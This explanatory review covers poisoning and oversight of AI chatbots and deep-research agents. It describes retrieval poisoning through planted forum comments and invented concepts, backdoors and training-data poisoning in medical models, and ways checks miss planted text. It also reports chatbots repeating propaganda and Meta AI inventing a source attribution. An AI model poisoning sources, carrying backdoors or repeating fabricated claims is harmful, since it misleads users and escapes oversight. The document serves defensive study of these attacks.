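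On the open web, anyone can add text to some of the pages that AI systems rely on. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied programs that run many web searches on a question and write a report with citations. They asked three open-source systems 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and local restaurants. Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites where users write the content, mostly Reddit. Some pages came up for more than one question, and one system retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group comparing products.

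The Cornell Tech team then simulated an attack without changing anything on the web. Their software sat between the search engine and the AI system. When the search returned a chosen page, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the short extract the system received. The attacker in this set-up did not need to know how the user would word the question.

| System | Runs in which the search returned the altered page | Reports that mentioned the invented name | Mentions when the search had returned the page |
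|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 61% | 31% | 51% |
| STORM | 76% | 37% | 49% |
| OmniThink | 57% | 22% | 38% |

When the systems received whole Reddit threads instead of extracts, the planted text made up less than 4% of what they read. The invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of the reports.

The risk varied a lot by topic. Searches about weight-loss supplements never returned the altered page, probably because they mostly led to health authorities and similar sites. However, after moderators of supplement forums reported real attempts of this kind, the team tested 460 questions about compounds with little good evidence. In 10% of its reports, the system recommended a nonexistent compound.

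All three systems used GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model, so a stronger one might be less likely to accept a lone recommendation. The simulation also assumed that moderators would leave the comment up. A test on the live web suggests that such attacks can work against commercial products, but not reliably. Southern (2026) reported in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* that researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite, and four tools cited it within a week. The attempt failed with most of the other topics they tried.

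Zhang and colleagues tested several defences, beginning with a blocklist of eight sites with user-written content, which stops the attack on those sites. They say the blocklist also makes the reports worse, but the loss they measured in Co-STORM was tiny. An automated grader's average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the system cited about 13 sources per report instead of 15. They note that the grader's scores mostly reflect writing quality and may not fall when first-hand experience is missing. This matters because someone asking how to cancel an internet contract may learn more from other customers than from the company. For medical questions, the blocklist seems worth the small loss in quality.

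Screening the retrieved text was less successful. A common method discards passages with unusually high perplexity, on the assumption that planted text reads oddly. Here the planted passages read more smoothly than genuine comments, so the method would have discarded genuine comments instead. The team also considered having a language model judge each passage. They calculated that this would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11% if it covered only user-written pages, and by 33% to 61% if it covered everything, but they did not test how many planted passages it would catch.

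Checking the finished reports did no better, although the team tried only a weak check. They measured how closely each poisoned report resembled the same system's report without the attack. These two reports were more alike than two clean reports on the same topic usually are, because the attack had changed only a sentence or so. A groundedness check would probably pass the poisoned report too, since the cited page does recommend the invented restaurant. A check against an outside source, such as a business register or a drug database, might well have caught the error. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about output oversight that uses independent facts.

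### What each control would have stopped

Vetted corpora, allowlists and content hashes stop different attacks.

| Attack | Vetted corpus | Allowlist | Content hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment added to a forum page (Zhang and colleagues) | Stops it, unless the collection takes in live forum pages | Stops it only if the forum is not on the list | Detects the change, but also every honest new comment |
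| Posts about an invented concept (Southern) | Stops them, unless a reviewer approves one | Stops them only if the site is not on the list | No help with a new page, which has no earlier version |
| Document slipped into a private collection (*PoisonedRAG*) | Stops it if nobody can bypass approval and the reviewer is not fooled | No effect inside the collection | Stops it if the software accepts only files with an approved hash |
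| Documents planted in a training corpus (Souly and colleagues) | Stops them only if developers train on nothing else and reviewers spot them | Leaves fewer ways in, but permitted sites may carry planted pages | Detects changes made after approval, not text planted before it |

A vetted corpus gives the best protection in every row, but the Icelandic archive showed that vetting can reduce coverage. Such a corpus is also too small to train a large general model, so in practice it protects only retrieval.

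How well an allowlist keeps out planted material depends on who can write on the permitted sites. Masanneck and colleagues' list for neurology questions had two domains, both run by a professional body, so a stranger's comment would have had little chance of getting in. A longer list that included Reddit or Wikipedia would have let the Cornell attack through. Product designers seem to differ widely on how much user-written material to allow. In the same 176 questions, 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research went to user-written pages, compared with 0.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research. Zhang and colleagues could not tell whether a deliberate rule caused the difference, and they did not attack either product.

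Hashes suit documents that should stay the same, such as a drug leaflet or a court decision. A hospital could record a web page's hash when it approves the page, then have its software check the hash at each fetch and withhold the page if even one word has changed. A busy forum page would be blocked almost at once because new posts would change its hash.

A hospital that vets its library well could still buy a model with a backdoor. Vetting makes it harder for an attacker to hide the trigger phrase in a retrieved document, but a user can still type it. Goh and colleagues therefore want hospitals to confirm where a model came from and have it tested for backdoors before clinicians use it. These tests examine the model's outputs and can cover only a small fraction of possible trigger phrases.

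## Whether reviewers can see what is wrong with an answer

Every form of output oversight, including testing a model for backdoors, depends on a reviewer recognising a bad answer. Some errors are visible in the text itself, such as a sum that doesn't add up. Most show only when someone compares the answer with a source, and a few appear only when a backdoor's trigger is present.

| Where the error shows | Example | What a reviewer needs |
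|---|---|---|
| In the answer itself | Two sentences that contradict each other | Careful reading |
| In the cited source | GPT-4o's "safest" dose of ibuprofen, which the cited study did not address | Time to open the citation |
| Only in some other source | An accurate summary of an outdated leaflet | Knowledge of the subject, or an independent reference |
| In what the answer leaves out | A summary without the leaflet's warning | The original leaflet, or a list of what the answer should contain |
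| Only in answers to a trigger | Planted advice that appears after a certain phrase | The trigger, or a check on every answer |

Fluent writing gives little away. In the Icelandic study, answers with weak sources read almost as well as the others.

### Poisoned models and a medical screen

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training tokens. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that this raised harmful completions by 4.8% but left scores on standard benchmarks unchanged. The harm appeared in ordinary medical text, without any trigger.

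The benchmarks probably missed the damage because they test medical knowledge broadly, and false material on a few subjects leaves most of that knowledge intact. Patil and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on benchmark scores as their main evidence of safety. They recommend testing for planted misinformation directly and comparing a model's answers with medical databases.

Alber's team screened text against a medical knowledge graph. According to Artsi and colleagues, the screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages (its recall), and 81.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision).

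A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as "verapamil – interacts with – metoprolol". A screen that uses one identifies the medical terms in an answer and the relation stated between them, then looks for a matching triple. If it finds none, it flags the answer.

The screen is limited by what its graph contains, so a true statement about a new drug may trigger a false alarm because nobody has entered the drug yet. The screen can also miss dangerous details attached to a correct relation. "Verapamil treats high blood pressure" matches the graph even if the answer recommends three times the right dose. If the answer omits a warning, there is no false triple for the screen to find.

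### Why most flags can be false alarms

A check with high recall can still be wrong most of the time when it flags an answer. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers, of which 1% are bad. A check with 92% recall catches 920 of the 1,000 bad answers. If it also flags 5% of the 99,000 good answers, it raises 4,950 false alarms. Only 16% of the 5,870 flagged answers are then bad.

In general, if *p* is the share of answers that are bad, *r* the recall and *f* the share of good answers that the check wrongly flags, then

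precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

| Share of answers that are bad | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,200 | 800 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 920 | 80 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 8 | 4,995 | 2% |

The check is equally good in all three rows, but it looks worse as the chatbot improves, because there are fewer bad answers to find and just as many good ones to flag by mistake.

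For the same reason, a hospital should not expect four in five flags to be right just because Alber's screen achieved that in a test. If half the test passages were harmful, the screen's recall and precision would imply a false-alarm rate of about 21%, meaning that it wrongly flagged that share of the sound passages. At that rate, only 4% of its flags would be right on a chatbot with 1% bad answers. If a fifth of the test passages were harmful, the false-alarm rate would be about 5%, as in the table. Buyers should therefore ask for a screen's false-alarm rate as well as its precision.

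### Fact-checking ordinary medical answers

Errors that nobody planted seem much harder for software to find. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested automated fact-checking on 540 answers to questions about mental health and pregnancy, in which clinicians had marked the errors. Software split each answer into claims and fetched ten passages for each claim from a collection of 30.3 million from PubMed, StatPearls and medical textbooks. A language model then judged whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted with each other or offered no evidence.

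Clinicians had marked 225 sentences as wrong. Five clinicians reviewed these again and upheld 86. The best combination of search method and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refuted a claim in only 22 of the 86, or 26%. When the team replaced the fixed collection with web search, GPT-5.4 caught 13 to 15 of the 86, or 15% to 17%.

One case shows how the web can mislead a checker. An answer treated dizziness on standing up as another name for orthostatic hypotension, which is a drop in blood pressure that may or may not cause dizziness. GPT-5.4 refuted this claim when it read the definitions in the fixed collection, but accepted it when it read web results, including a UCLA Health page that used the two terms interchangeably. An allowlist would probably have let the page through because it came from a respectable hospital system. But the test included only 86 errors, so the difference between the fixed collection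 and the web could partly be chance.

GPT-5.4 caught the same number of errors at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, despite using eight times as many reasoning tokens. Mistral Small 3, a small, older model, caught the most errors, 30 of the 86. But Huang and colleagues found every reasoning step sound in only 64% of Mistral's judgments, compared with 89% of GPT-5.4's, and they attributed Mistral's success mostly to luck.

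When the team also counted "no evidence" and conflicting evidence as signs of an error, GPT-5.4's recall rose to 56%. However, its precision was 47%, so it also flagged about 54 of the 139 sentences that the clinicians had cleared. For ten of the 48 errors it caught, it gave a different reason from the clinicians'.

The full set of answers is a real example of the base-rate problem. The original labels mark 224 of its 10,174 sentences as wrong. GPT-5.4 caught 17% of these, and its F1 score of 8.4% implies a precision of about 6%, which means it flagged roughly 680 sentences, about 38 of them correctly. In the smaller set, where more than a third of the sentences were wrong, the same system's precision was 56%.

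The gap between 92% recall in Alber's study and 26% here is probably due largely to the kinds of errors involved. Misinformation written for an experiment is likely to state something plainly false, while these clinicians often objected to a loose term or a recommendation that suited the wrong patients. The fact-checking software did much better on SciFact, a standard test made up of short scientific claims, where it caught 81% of the false ones. The collection it searched contained about 90% of the papers behind those claims. For the medical answers, only 14.5% of the passages fetched by the best search method were relevant, reliable, specific to the right patients and clear enough to settle the claim.

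Huang and colleagues' results show that a high score on a medical benchmark is a poor guide to how well a model checks answers. The researchers call the models' limits fundamental, but a test of six models can't show that, and newer models may well do better.

The clinicians' labels were also unreliable, since the second panel rejected well over half of the original objections. In 63 cases it removed the factual error label, and in 39 it decided that the original reviewer had only made a general comment. The second panel had seen the votes and reasoning of six checking models. If this swayed the panel, it may have dropped some real errors that the software had missed, and the software's true recall would be even lower.

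### Support in Google's AI Overviews

Checking whether a cited page supports a claim should be easier than checking whether the claim is true. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) checked the citations in the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. They entered trending searches over 40 days and collected 7,583 summaries. A language model split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the text of the cited pages.

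It found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with one another on 1.4%. Whether a claim was supported had little to do with how credible its sources were, so choosing more credible sources would not be enough to fix the problem.

Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. But the software did not read pages on social media or YouTube, and if all of those pages supported the claims in question, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the unsupported share, because the forecast pages had often changed by the time the software read them.

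In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements, whereas Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims.

The two studies differed in almost every respect. Xu and colleagues' figure came from just 74 health summaries, prompted by popular searches. Agnoli and colleagues used questions written to test chatbots. These questions averaged 44 words and often described a complicated situation. Agnoli and colleagues also used stricter checking software. It agreed with people on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements the people found support where the software did not. The 56.7% figure is already corrected for this and has a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 69%.

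The choice of checker can matter even more. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited three commercial "AI scribes", which listen to medical consultations and draft the notes. When they changed only the reviewing model's instructions, keeping the model and the evidence the same, the share of suspected errors it confirmed went from 9.3% to 79.0%. Switching to a different model with the same strict instructions raised the share of notes flagged from 27.8% to 54.8%. A published error rate therefore means little without a description of the check that produced it.

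Support from a source was also a poor guide to accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the summaries against criteria that physicians had written for each question, and found no correlation between a summary's accuracy and the share of its statements that had support. Summaries with no citations scored about as well as the others. Gemini may have answered mostly from its training and attached the citations afterwards, though the study could not test this. If the support checker was unreliable, it would also have hidden a modest correlation. Even so, a hospital that measured only groundedness would learn little about whether its chatbot's advice was correct.

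### People checking a machine's suggestions

If software produces too many false alarms, somebody has to sort through them. People who do this are prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

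| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half the ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong. Participants rated images rather than written answers, and none had to decide whether a citation supported a claim, so the size of the effect may differ for a pharmacist reading a draft.

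Experiments closer to that task are also worrying. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports an experiment with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice from an AI made them less accurate than they were with no advice, though correct advice helped them a great deal. People who defer to a system that is usually right can make better decisions overall and still be poor at catching its mistakes.

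The same review reports that people defer more to the AI when its answer is harder to check. Explanations from the AI do not reliably help, and sometimes increase trust in a wrong recommendation. A link to the exact source passage might help more than a paragraph of reasoning, because it makes checking quicker.

A trial in real clinics offers some contrary evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had received a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by physicians who had not. Software could not reliably tell the two groups of notes apart, and the physicians' diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The physicians evidently did not just copy the chatbot. But the comparison did not single out cases where the chatbot was wrong, so it can't show how many of the chatbot's errors they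 would have caught.

None of these experiments tested what happens when errors are rare. In visual-search experiments, people miss more targets when targets seldom appear. A pharmacist who has read 200 sound drafts in a row may well be less alert than a radiologist who meets a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, so experiments with many errors could overstate how often reviewers catch errors in practice. A hospital could test this by slipping a few drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the pharmacist stops, while making sure none reaches a patient.

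### Finding what is missing

Automated reviewers are particularly weak at detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues measured this using pairs of consultation notes that were identical except for one known error. They created the error either by removing a fact that the transcript established or by adding or altering something.

The first test used the usual method, in which a language model reads the transcript and the note and scores the note. A GPT model told to consider both accuracy and completeness flagged 58.7% of the notes with added or altered content. It flagged only 4.7% of the notes with omissions, fewer than the 5.7% of perfect notes it flagged. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the same instructions, flagging 90.9% of the notes with added or altered content, 19.9% of those with omissions and 2.1% of the perfect notes, but the gap between the two kinds of error was just as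 clear.

Rewording the instructions, taking several votes and optimising the prompt's wording did not solve the problem. Fox and colleagues think a model struggles with "is anything missing?" because an omission leaves no text to examine. They got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript, then check whether each one appeared in the note.

One version did this in several steps. It caught 24.6% of the omissions and flagged 2.7% of the perfect notes, and each flag named the missing fact. Another did everything in a single request and caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. Both usually failed when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. For example, an examination finding might be absent from the examination section while the conclusion still relied on it.

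The multi-step method was also poor at finding other errors, flagging only three of 20 notes with added or altered content in a smaller test. A hospital would need to run both kinds of check. Fox's employer, Composo, sells AI evaluation, so it has an interest in showing that common checks fall short. However, the team has released its test notes and prompts for others to use.

Agnoli and colleagues' study of Google's summaries also suggests that checking for specific problems reveals more than a general check. When the grading model applied the general criterion that a summary should contain no factual errors, 93.4% of summaries passed. For 2,065 questions, the physicians had also named particular false or harmful claims to look for, such as advice to test a patient's blood every two weeks when a drug could become toxic within days. The model found at least one such claim in 22.2% of the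 summaries for those questions, and in 28% of the summaries that had passed the general check.

It is less clear whether people share software's weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors. But *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) found a different pattern in AI-drafted replies to patients. Clinicians seem to have rejected many of the bad drafts, since the ones they chose to use averaged 0.27 errors, down from 0.69. The errors that remained were more often subtle, such as failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care or what to do if symptoms got worse. A busy clinician can see that a draft answers the patient's question without thinking of what else it should have covered.

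Using several reviewers helps because they miss different things. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were deletions. Adding reviewers also adds false alarms, which Litvak did not count. If three checks each wrongly flagged 5% of good answers, independently, together they would flag about 14% of good answers.

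### Errors that appear only with a trigger

Checking every live answer is more likely to catch a backdoor than testing before release or reading a sample, because it covers every answer the trigger produces. Suppose a planted phrase makes a chatbot say that metoprolol and verapamil are safe together. A screen based on drug facts could flag the reply the first time a patient used the phrase, even if nobody knew it was a trigger. A pharmacist who approves every draft could also catch it.

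This works only if the triggered answer contains an error that the check can detect. If the phrase instead makes the chatbot leave out the warning, the screen finds no false claim, and the pharmacist may see nothing wrong with a short, sensible reply. Even if the screen flags an error, it could look like an isolated mistake among thousands of false alarms. To discover the backdoor, someone would have to compare the flagged answers and notice that several came from questions containing the same phrase.

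## What search engines show about choosing sources at scale

Long before chatbots, search companies had more web pages than editors could vet and more search results than reviewers could read. They started with human editors, moved to automatic ranking, and then used human judgment to test the ranking. Chatbots that search the web now depend on that ranking.

### Directories edited by people

Yahoo started in 1994 as a directory of websites sorted into categories. Someone looking for chess sites would click on recreation, then games, then board games. Editors looked at each site before listing it, so the directory worked much like a long allowlist.

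Yahoo's editors struggled to keep up. Sullivan (2017), in *RIP DMOZ*, recalls complaints that Yahoo had become too powerful and that getting a site listed was too hard. In June 1998, a small group of engineers launched a rival edited by volunteers, which became the Open Directory Project, better known as DMOZ. Reisner (2003), in *OpenDirectory*, describes it as a response to Yahoo's apparent inability to handle the volume of submissions.

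DMOZ, also called the Open Directory Project, rejected most people who applied to be editors, and new editors usually started with one small category. Its *ODP Guidelines* set out which sites editors should include and covered spamming and conflicts of interest. A program called Robozilla visited the listed sites and flagged any that seemed to have moved or disappeared for an editor to check.

| Date | Sites listed | Editors |
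|---|---|---|
| Late 1998 | About 100,000 | About 4,500 |
| February 2003 | Over 3.8 million | 55,084 |
| April 2013 | 5.2 million | 97,584 |
| October 2015 | 4.0 million | No figure |

The later editor totals include people who had stopped contributing. In August 2006, only about 7,330 unpaid editors were active, and DMOZ had passed four million listings almost three years earlier. At four million listings, each active editor had about 550 to maintain.

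*Submitting to the ODP*, a guide for website owners from about 2002, says volunteers processed most submissions quickly. But if a category's editor suddenly disappeared, sites submitted to it could go unreviewed for a long time.

Old entries needed work too. DMOZ once let CNN list individual news articles in the directory. That stopped in 2004, and in January 2008 DMOZ deleted all the CNN links because they were out of date and not worth maintaining. The Icelandic archive also went out of date.

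Yahoo closed its directory in December 2014, and AOL, which owned DMOZ, closed it in March 2017. Sullivan wrote in *DMOZ has officially closed after nearly 19 years* that search engines had made both directories archaic. In his view, Google won because it could search every page on the web and still return results as relevant as a human editor's.

This history is good evidence that approving sites one by one can't cover the web. It is weak evidence about quality, because nobody showed that the sites in DMOZ were worse than the ones Google ranked highly. AOL had also cut DMOZ's funding and staff over the years. The history provides little evidence about whether a hospital can approve a few hundred leaflets, which is a far smaller job.

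### Ranking pages by their links

In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the 1998 paper describing Google's prototype, Brin and Page accepted that human-maintained lists covered popular topics well. But they called the lists "subjective, expensive to build and maintain, slow to improve" and unable to cover every obscure topic. Their prototype had fetched 24 million pages and could index that many in less than a week. The human-edited directory DMOZ never listed more than a fraction of that number, although a single listing often covered a whole site.

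Search engines that matched keywords returned too much junk, so covering more pages was not enough. Brin and Page searched each of the four leading commercial engines for its own name, and only one listed itself in the top ten results. On one popular engine, the top result for "Bill Clinton" was a joke of the day. People would look only at the first few dozen results, so Brin and Page wanted very high precision there, even if their engine missed some relevant pages.

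Their solution, PageRank, treats a link as a vote. A page scores well if many pages link to it, or if a few high-scoring pages do. A page that links to several others splits its vote between them. If pages T₁ to Tₙ link to page A, then

PR(A) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × (PR(T₁)/C(T₁) + … + PR(Tₙ)/C(Tₙ))

Here C(T) is the number of links going out of page T, and *d* is usually 0.85. Brin and Page explain the formula with an imaginary "random surfer" who clicks on links but sometimes gets bored and jumps to a random page. With *d* at 0.85, the surfer follows a link 85% of the time. A page's score reflects how often the surfer lands on it.

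Suppose the web has only three pages about metoprolol. A hospital page links to a drug reference and a patient forum. The forum links to the drug reference, which links back to the hospital page. The software gives every page a score of 1, applies the formula to all three, and repeats the calculation with the new scores until they settle.

| Page | Start | After one round | After two rounds | Final score |
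|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 1 | 1.000 | 1.361 | 1.163 |
| Forum | 1 | 0.575 | 0.575 | 0.644 |
| Drug reference | 1 | 1.425 | 1.064 | 1.192 |

The drug reference comes first because both of the other pages link to it. The hospital has only one incoming link but scores almost as well, because that link carries the reference's whole vote. The forum comes last because it gets only half of the hospital's vote.

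People chose the links behind this ranking, but nobody read the pages to produce it, and the scores don't depend on whether the pages are right about metoprolol. PageRank in effect adds up small acts of curation by everyone who runs a website, and links from professional editors can count for more. Brin and Page point out that a page may be worth looking at even if its only link comes from Yahoo's home page, since Yahoo probably wouldn't link to a poor one. Google also ran a directory from 2000 to 2011, based on listings from DMOZ, the Open Directory Project. The project's *Who We Are And What We Do* lists Google among the search engines it supplied.

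These votes are easy to fake. In the formula above, a page that nobody links to still scores 0.15. If its only link goes to an online pill shop, it adds 0.85 × 0.15, or about 0.13, to the shop's score. A spammer who sets up nine such pages gives the shop a score of 1.30, which puts it above the drug reference.

Brin and Page mention a variation that blocks this trick by sending the surfer's random jumps only to a chosen page or group of pages. They say this can make it "nearly impossible to deliberately mislead the system". If all the jumps go to the hospital page, the spammer's nine pages score zero and have nothing to pass on. The protection comes from a short list of starting pages that a person has vetted. It is incomplete because the spammer could still post a link on the patient forum, which the hospital page links to.

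### What human judgment became

"People don't choose or arrange results on Search", according to Google, but people do judge the results, and engineers use those judgments to change the software. In the 1998 prototype, trusted users could already rate the results of their searches, and the system saved the ratings. When Brin and Page changed the ranking formula, they could see how the change affected all the earlier searches that users had rated.

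Google now pays thousands of quality raters to do this work. In a typical "side-by-side" test, Google shows a rater two sets of results for the same search, one from the current system and one from a version with a proposed change. The rater judges how well the pages in each set meet the searcher's need, following published guidelines. Raters also consider the expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness of the content.

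The ratings do not directly change any page's position. Google's John Mueller repeated in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026). But the ratings' indirect effect may have grown. Google said in 2018 that it did not use them to train its ranking software, but some search consultants have since seen signs that it now does. If they are right, raters are training the software to recognise good sources, much as Kim and colleagues' experts trained their filter to recognise useful passages.

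Google's spam policies also forbid manipulation, such as buying links to raise a page's ranking. A site that breaks these policies may rank lower or not appear in results at all. Google removes some individual pages too, for example after a valid copyright complaint.

| Who decides | What they look at | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Directory editor | One website | The site gets a listing or it doesn't |
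| Website owner | A page worth linking to | The page's score rises slightly |
| Quality rater | Results for a sample of searches | Engineers keep or drop a change to the ranking |
| Spam team | Attempts to manipulate the ranking | The offending site falls or disappears |
| Staff handling removals | One page that someone has complained about | The page disappears from the results |

Quality rating falls between input curation and output oversight. Raters look at a search engine's outputs, but they don't stop bad results from reaching the person who searched. They influence the rule for choosing sources without approving any source themselves. When a chatbot reads the search results, that rule also determines what the chatbot reads, so the raters indirectly curate its inputs.

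This arrangement lets a little human judgment affect many searches, because a better ranking rule can improve the results for a large share of the "billions of queries every day" that Google's *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2022) mention. But the raters see only a sample. If they judged 100,000 searches on a day with a billion, they would see 0.01% of them. A rule that works well on common searches can therefore fail on an obscure one without any rater noticing, and false stories have the least competition on obscure subjects.

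### False claims in chatbots' answers

A person using a search engine sees the names of several sites and can pick one. A chatbot reads the results and usually merges them into a single answer. The user can still open the citations, but the interviews with AVA's users showed that people seldom do unless something looks odd.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, has tested how often chatbots repeat false claims about the news. Its report *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares audits of ten leading chatbots in August 2024 and August 2025. The first two rows of the table are NewsGuard's figures. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that every remaining answer rejected the false claim.

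| Chatbots' answers | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it, as a share of answers that weren't refusals | 26% | 35% |

NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search. Earlier chatbots often refused to discuss an event or replied that it was too recent. Once chatbots could search the web, they answered every question, sometimes relying on sites that propagandists or content farms had filled with false stories.

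That explanation is plausible, but "nearly doubled" makes the change sound worse than it was. Because the chatbots had stopped refusing to answer, they gave more correct answers as well as more false ones. Among the questions they answered, the false share rose by about a third. The Icelandic study found a similar trade-off between coverage and trust. Whether the 2025 chatbots were worse overall depends on how much more harm a false answer does than a refusal.

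The rate has since fallen somewhat. In the January edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. NewsGuard retested them in May but did not put an overall rate on the report's public page.

These percentages are rough. The 2026 audits used only ten false claims each, so one unusually hard claim could move the result by several points. The claims also change from one audit to the next because they come from the news. NewsGuard sells ratings of sources, so it stands to gain if AI companies decide that their chatbots need help choosing sources.

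### Planted articles or missing ones

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots had repeated false claims from the Pravda network in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. The network is a large group of Kremlin-linked websites that publish pro-Russian stories in bulk. NewsGuard suggested that the publishers' real aim was to get these stories into AI training data or the search results that chatbots read. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

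Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, proposed *data voids* as a different explanation. A data void is a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches for such a subject may find only unreliable pages, whether or not anyone wrote them for chatbots to read.

The team asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions on one day in April 2025. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three concerned well-known false claims that major news outlets had debunked, and five matched very specific stories that only Pravda sites had covered, such as claims about biological laboratories in Armenia. The team asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers.

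Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim. Gemini did so most often, in 13.5% of its answers. When the team repeated a question, Gemini's verdict on the claim differed in 17% of comparisons, versus 3% to 4% for the other chatbots.

The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers (8%), almost all of them from Copilot. Four of those answers used the site to support the false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or connected it to known disinformation, but about a third of them treated the Pravda site as one side of "conflicting reports". Of the 34 answers, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions and 20 were to the very specific ones. None were to questions about the three widely debunked claims.

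Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations across all kinds of questions. The pattern they found shows that the network had not displaced good coverage where such coverage existed, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A propagandist who wanted to influence chatbots would do well to write about subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern. The team acknowledges that people can create data voids artificially.

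The gap between 5% and 33% probably also reflects differences in method. According to Alyukov and colleagues, NewsGuard used obscure questions designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards, and it counted some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation. It also didn't publish its full list of questions or scoring rules. Their own study used only 13 questions, all in English, and they call it preliminary.

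People keep trying to influence chatbots whether or not their attempts work. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a website posing as an American think tank that published a hundred reports in nine days, none with a named author. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute traced the site to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The payment is evidence of an intent to influence chatbots, but it is not evidence that any chatbot changed its answers.

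The two explanations call for different remedies from a curator. A blocklist of Pravda sites would solve much of the problem if the cause is planted articles, but if the cause is a lack of reliable coverage, it would remove the bad page without giving the chatbot a better one. Either the chatbot then has to say that it found no good source, which chatbots had largely stopped doing by 2025, or somebody has to write the missing article. Alyukov and colleagues recommend that search engines warn users when a search falls into a data void and pass the warning on to chatbots. They also suggest that search companies work with news organisations to fill the gaps in advance.

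### Chatbots compared with ordinary search results

In August 2026, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* reported an experiment that compared chatbots with an ordinary search engine, which none of these audits did. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025, along with its own fact-checks. The researchers wrote two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, and the researchers asked several chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it.

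The team put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots and four search engines. NPR counted an answer as a successful rebuttal only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed the claim or its source accurately somewhere, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots met this standard about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the monastery question.

NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it did nothing to challenge the story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By that standard, chatbots failed less often than search results. The search engines' AI summaries failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries rebutted most of the stories, Microsoft Bing's failed on most, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing showed a summary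 for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on only a few cases.

The scoring was lenient for both search engines and chatbots. A search engine passed if one good link appeared on the first page, even if most people would have clicked on something else. A chatbot could avoid a complete failure by adding a caveat late in its answer. When asked about an invented report that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

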